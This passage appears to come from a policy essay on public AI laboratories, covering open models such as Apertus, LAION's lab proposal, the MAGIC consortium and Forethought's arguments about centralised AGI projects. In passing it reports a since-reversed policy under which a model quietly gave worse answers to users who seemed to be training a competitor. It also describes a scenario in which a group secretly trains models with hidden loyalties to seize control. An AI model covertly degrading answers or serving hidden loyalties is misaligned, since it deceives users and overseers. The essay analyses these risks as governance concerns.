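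Prelude is also a base model, which continues a text and has not been trained to answer requests. An ordinary user can't yet switch to it from ChatGPT, though a version that follows instructions is due within weeks. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) noted that the data for the final phase, about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, had not yet been released, so outsiders could not yet reconstruct the whole training run. A larger model with 32 billion parameters is under way.

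### Konwinski's research commons

Some people in the industry want a larger open effort. In July 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, called for a research commons with frontier-scale computing, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* objects that a few private laboratories now decide who may work at the frontier. It gives the example of an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which a model could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor.

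Both of his companies build products on AI models and would benefit from cheaper and better open ones. This doesn't make him wrong, but it shows that a commons can favour one part of the industry over another. He also concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, and hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas the companies have missed. That could produce excellent science while most customers still depend on the largest laboratories.

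### Chips, clouds and distribution

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that openness by itself does little to reduce concentration in the industry. A free model still needs chips, cloud computing and a way to reach users, and a few large companies dominate all of these.

Apertus relies on technology companies. Its developers trained it on Nvidia chips, and staff from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE helped write *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of the work. The public service runs partly on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon Web Services. Other public projects depend on companies for the model itself. The fourth version of SEA-LION consists mostly of adapted Google and Alibaba models, and the European Commission's translators built their July 2026 model on Mistral's Mixtral, Slator reported.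 The Public AI Network also acknowledges that when public developers release a model but can't afford to run it for users, commercial hosting companies profit from it.

The network's answer is to build public alternatives at each level, including computing, data and models, and eventually a utility that combines them. This works best for cloud computing, because an open model can move between providers. Public AI already spreads requests across partners in several countries, so the service might continue if Amazon withdrew. Depending on an easily replaced supplier is much less serious than depending on the only company that has the model.

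Public AI is a weaker remedy for concentration in chips, which neither the network nor LAION proposes to make. It is also weak on distribution, because a public website cannot match the reach of Microsoft Office. Governments could widen distribution by adopting public models in their own offices and schools. Ticino has shown that this can work for translation, but a ministry would be reluctant to impose a clearly worse general assistant on its staff.

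### Models that cannot be recalled

Open release also carries a risk of misuse. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take back downloaded copies. Xu and colleagues accept this. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, they tested versions with the refusals removed to see how useful the model would be for purposes such as building weapons. They also asked users to agree to a usage policy before downloading it. They conclude that the main protection against malicious use is the model's limited ability.

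That is a reasonable defence for Apertus today, but it would no longer hold if Public AI succeeded. A public model good enough to draw customers away from the leading companies would also be more useful to an attacker, and like Apertus, it could not be recalled.

To address misuse, LAION relied on countermeasures that its safety laboratories would develop. Konwinski similarly argues that safety comes from having many researchers find and correct errors. Both are right that wider access helps defenders, and when outsiders find a flaw in an open model, developers can fix it in the next one. But neither shows that defenders would finish this work before someone misused the copies already in circulation.

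Vincent and colleagues rely more on public control over how a model is built, and accept that full transparency can conflict with safety. They also point out that the same weights can be public, private or open-source. A public body could therefore withhold the weights of its most dangerous models and offer those models only through a monitored service that it could correct or shut down. Without their own copies, users would have to trust the public operator not to cut them off, as they must trust private companies now.

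## Would a public laboratory spread power or gather it?

A public laboratory that works alongside the AI companies adds a competitor. One that absorbs the companies, or that governments protect by banning rival work, replaces several centres of power with one. Both are called "CERN for AI", so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, lists this choice among the questions that a plan for such a project leaves open. Planners must also decide which countries take part, what companies get for joining, whether the project is a government agency or a non-profit, who makes the big and small decisions, and who may sell the results. LAION asked for machines and open models, but did not ask governments to stop OpenAI or Google from building their own. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition announced in the European Commission's *Turning strategy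 into action* (2026), would also add to what companies do rather than replace it. It will fund one project to train a large European model.

But a public laboratory that starts alongside private projects can end up replacing them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. It would begin with a pilot, scale up gradually and then "fold in remaining projects". Brundage's preferred version would also grow gradually. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 percent, and so on until the joint project led the field. Because no single step looks like the creation of a monopoly, the process is easier to start, but opponents would also find it harder to object in time.

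### MAGIC

The clearest case of replacement is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One highly secure facility would do all the world's advanced AI research, and its member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Cloud companies would block larger training runs, and members would restrict exports of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Staff would work in separate compartments on systems isolated from the internet, and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. All members would share the benefits, such as medical discoveries.

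MAGIC is meant to prevent an uncontrolled AI from causing a catastrophe, and the plan needs a monopoly to do that. The same monopoly would defeat LAION's purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 calculations per training run. Training the larger Apertus model took about six times as many (6 calculations per parameter per token × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24), so MAGIC would have outlawed the most developed example of Public AI. OpenEuroLLM's much smaller Prelude 9B, at about 5.4 × 10^23, would have stayed legal. The limit reflected the models of 2023, but the plan was to lower it as training methods improved.

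*Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for reducing extinction risk, presents MAGIC as a way to give the world "democratic oversight" of the most dangerous systems. That oversight would depend heavily on how the member states voted, which Hausenloy and colleagues leave open. Because rival development would be illegal, nobody outside the consortium would have a comparable model to check its claims against.

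### The case against a single project

When several AI projects merge, the new one has more computing power and staff than any of them had before. It also no longer faces rival developers, the outsiders best placed to expose wrongdoing because they have the expertise to spot it and a reason to publicise it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes two other ways a merger concentrates power. A company with rivals has to sell its best models or lose customers, whereas a single project can keep its best models for itself. A government would also be more closely involved with one project than with each of five, because its attention is limited. In Forethought's worst case, a small group secretly trains the project's models to be loyal to the group and uses them to seize permanent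 control.

Good design could reduce these risks, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Forethought objects that such arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. Competition restrains a company even when nobody enforces a rule, but rules restrain a very powerful project only while somebody can still enforce them. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain.

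The main counterargument is that a single project would be easier to make safe. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that if safety and security require a large initial investment, making it once is more efficient than having every frontier developer make it separately. A joint project could also pause when a member country raised a serious concern. Brundage adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model.

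Sastry and colleagues don't fully endorse this argument. They point out that several teams trying different approaches might make progress faster, and warn that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions" of international organisations' power in history. Forethought also doubts the security benefit, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract more serious attacks. The argument is strongest for racing between companies, which a merger would largely end, and much weaker for racing between countries, since a merged Western project might prompt China to speed up.

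Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) is more favourable. It tentatively supports a project with at least a temporary monopoly, provided that a coalition of democracies controls it. Each government would insist on checks because it would fear losing power to the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI began improving itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might gain enough of an advantage to become, in effect, a world government. In that case, a coalition would be safer than one country or one chief executive.

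Much of the difference between the two views comes from comparing a public laboratory with different alternatives. A coalition is clearly better than a project run by the US government alone, one of the comparisons in the 2026 note. But the note lists concentration of power among the main concerns when it compares a coalition with well-regulated private companies.

### What applies to LAION's laboratory

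Most of Forethought's case does not apply to the laboratory LAION proposed. The laboratory would not remove any competitors, and it would release its models, so it could not keep the best ones for itself. Outsiders could also use the open weights and training data to look for hidden loyalties in its models, although they might not find them.

Closeness to government is harder to avoid, since governments would fund and oversee the laboratory. LAION's board would also decide which researchers got time on what might be the largest public machine available to them. Researchers it turned down might have to rely on a company instead. Schuhmann's open-access rule works only while there is enough computing time for everyone. This power is minor compared with a monopoly on AGI, but it would matter to scientists whose careers depended on the machine.

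LAION's laboratory wouldn't provide the safety benefits of a merger either, because it would add another developer to the race and publish the weights that a merged project would guard. Sastry and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which the laboratory could first offer its model through an API or through licensed bodies in each member country, then publish the weights once other models were more capable. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but users would have to wait until then to get their own copy.

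### One site or several

The location of the machines also affects who has power over them, because the host country can seize them or cut off their electricity. Large models are easier to train at a single site, because thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection delays them all.

In a 2023 interview with Hahn in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, Jitsev said that training a model of GPT-4's size needed one powerful machine in one place. Inside such a machine, each step between connections takes about 100 nanoseconds. Light takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel 500 kilometres through an optical fibre, 25,000 times as long. According to the article's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 GPUs. Splitting the work among machines with 5,000 GPUs each would make training at least ten times slower, so it might take more than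 a year.

In the same article, Bernhard Schölkopf, who chaired the ELLIS network, doubted that EU countries would agree quickly on a common site. He also worried that one project could occupy the only machine for months, and wanted several clusters on the scale of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna.

Jitsev was talking about a single training run and Schölkopf about how many machines Europe should have, so their positions can be reconciled. Several clusters, each big enough for a large run, would satisfy both, though they would cost more. LAION's 100,000 chips could handle four runs of GPT-4's estimated size at once. That would shorten the wait for computing time, but one country would still host all the chips.

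Training across several sites has since become more practical, at least for companies with fast private networks. Google reported in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across multiple data centres. Sastry and colleagues expected that methods that need less communication could let developers split more training runs this way, although they considered it infeasible at the time to train on huge numbers of scattered gaming chips. Forethought's 2026 plan would spread computing across several sites, half of it in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Training across national supercomputers would be harder without dedicated links between them, so Jitsev's point probably still holds for much of Europe's public computing.

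A network of laboratories would spread out more than the machines. Citing Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Hausenloy and colleagues consider a version of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would be politically attractive because more countries could host a laboratory and none would hold everything. The laboratories could check one another's results, and if a government took over its local laboratory, the others could continue.

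Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a network would be harder to secure and control. It would also divide the computing power. If ten laboratories shared LAION's 100,000 chips equally, each would have 10,000, well under half of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. They could pool their chips for one large run, but they would then have to agree on what to train and would lose much of their independence.

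### Too weak to matter?

Other critics expect a public laboratory to have too little power. One argued in a 2026 forum post that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up with the companies, would do little for safety. The critic added that the versions that would help, such as a pause in development followed by a merger of the leading companies, are unrealistic. The critic wants governments to agree first on "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects facilities. This argument depends on the assumption that the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix.

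An inspection body might well make AI safer, but the same companies would still own the models, so it would not resolve LAION's complaint about dependence. Inspection also has practical problems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question whether anyone could verify limits on AI development and whether states would accept the monitoring required. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build extremely capable systems on widely available hardware. MAGIC's moratorium faces the same difficulties.

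The prediction that a public laboratory would lag behind has better support. In an interview for *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026), the EFAI adviser Sankowski blames part of Europe's weakness on national silos and duplicated research networks. The 35 models in the headline suggest that small, separate projects fall behind, but they are weaker evidence against a shared laboratory and might even be a reason to build one.

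Even a large shared laboratory would face much richer competitors. Grimm points out in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that Meta planned to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, and was still failing to catch up with the leaders. CFG's proposed laboratory would spend roughly a tenth of Meta's figure per year. CFG also estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year, and concludes that Europe should hurry. If that growth continued, a laboratory that took three years to build would face a cost about 43 times higher than when it was planned.

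*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, because a successful European project would be so expensive. Experts whose views are summarised in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) called models behind the frontier "an imperfect substitute" and thought the next one to two years could be decisive. They met in April 2026, and EFAI is due to start work about a year later.

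### Is second best good enough?

A commenter on Grimm's article said Europe should build models even if they remain steps behind the frontier, so that it has its own assets and foreign owners cannot charge whatever they like. Sastry and colleagues offer some support for such a public competitor. A publicly funded project would have different incentives from a company's and might push companies to compete on more than they do now.

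How far the reply works for prices depends on the gap between the public and commercial models. In the earlier example, a public model worth €20 a month to a user and costing €2 limited the price of a commercial model worth €30 to €12. If the commercial model improves until it is worth €60 and the public one stays the same, the company can charge €42. The user still gains at least €18, because the public model remains available. So a public model that falls behind can still guarantee users that gain, while doing less and less to limit the leading company's earnings.

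Even that protection shrinks if the weaker model loses value. Grimm argues that in areas such as legal work, financial trading and competition between firms, slightly better performance can bring a much larger reward, so "the second mover earns nothing". A law firm using the public model might lose cases to one using the best model. If that made the public model worth only €5 to the firm, the firm's guaranteed gain would drop to €3. This problem doesn't arise when Ticino translates cantonal documents, because it isn't competing with anyone who has a better model.

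The reply therefore holds only if a good model is enough for a large share of users, those users can switch to it without great expense, and somebody keeps paying to update and run it. To lower prices, the public model must offer something that free models from Google and Alibaba do not. Reducing dependence requires less, since even a mediocre model on a user's own machines is useful when a foreign government blocks a better one. Grimm is sceptical even of this, and describes the older Opus 4.8 as painful to use after Fable, but a hospital or a tax office would be better off with a painful model than with none.

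Grimm accepts that catching up would become much easier if progress slowed. The companies could no longer use their best models and the revenue from them to pull further ahead, so a patient public laboratory might close the gap.

### Checks on a laboratory that succeeds

A public laboratory can restrain the companies only if its models are good enough to take their customers. By then, many people would rely on its decisions about what to build, release and withhold, so it would need strong checks on its power. A weaker laboratory would need few checks but would do little about concentration. The founders of a strong one would be wise to agree on the checks early, while they can still credibly threaten to withhold money and computers.

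Brundage would put the most capable systems in one project but divide the decisions about them among many people. Other work, including *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), proposes checks for the same purpose.

| Proposed check | Source | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members | Forethought | One large member deciding alone |
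| Every founding member can shut down the data centres, and each holds part of the encrypted model weights | Forethought | The host country seizing the project |
| Members must renegotiate the arrangement after a fixed period | Forethought | Temporary powers becoming permanent |
| Limits on advertising, media investments and lobbying | Forethought | The project buying political influence |
| Several parties must digitally sign off a large training run | Sastry and colleagues | One party starting a dangerous run |
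| Randomly selected people make some decisions | Brundage | Members voting for their own advantage |
| Whistleblowing channels, and removal of leaders after serious breaches | Brundage | Leaders lying about what the systems do |
| A separate team measures risks, and the project prepares for internal power grabs | *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Managers judging their own work, or taking control |

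Some of these would constrain a large member less than they appear to. Forethought would give the United States 52 percent of the votes to make the plan acceptable to Washington. That is enough to pass ordinary decisions alone and to block any major one, including the release of a model's weights. A European government that joined because of the June 2026 cut-off would still need American consent to release the weights of a model it had helped pay for.

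Vetoes can also be misused. Sastry and colleagues note that requiring several signatures stops one party from acting alone but gives each signatory great power to obstruct. Brundage worries that a country with a secret AI project could vote to slow the shared project while its own caught up.

Anyone could download the model weights from LAION's open laboratory, so there would be no need to split them. The laboratory would need published rules for allocating computing time, protection for staff who report wrongdoing, and a board that its funders can't quietly replace. It would also need a firm limit on absorbing other developers, or it could grow into the kind of project that Forethought warns about.

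Outsiders must also be able to see how the laboratory spends its money. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) finds that the EU increasingly shapes AI through funding decisions and partnerships with companies, which are much harder to scrutinise than legislation. A European laboratory set up through such decisions and partnerships could escape most public oversight even if it were publicly owned.
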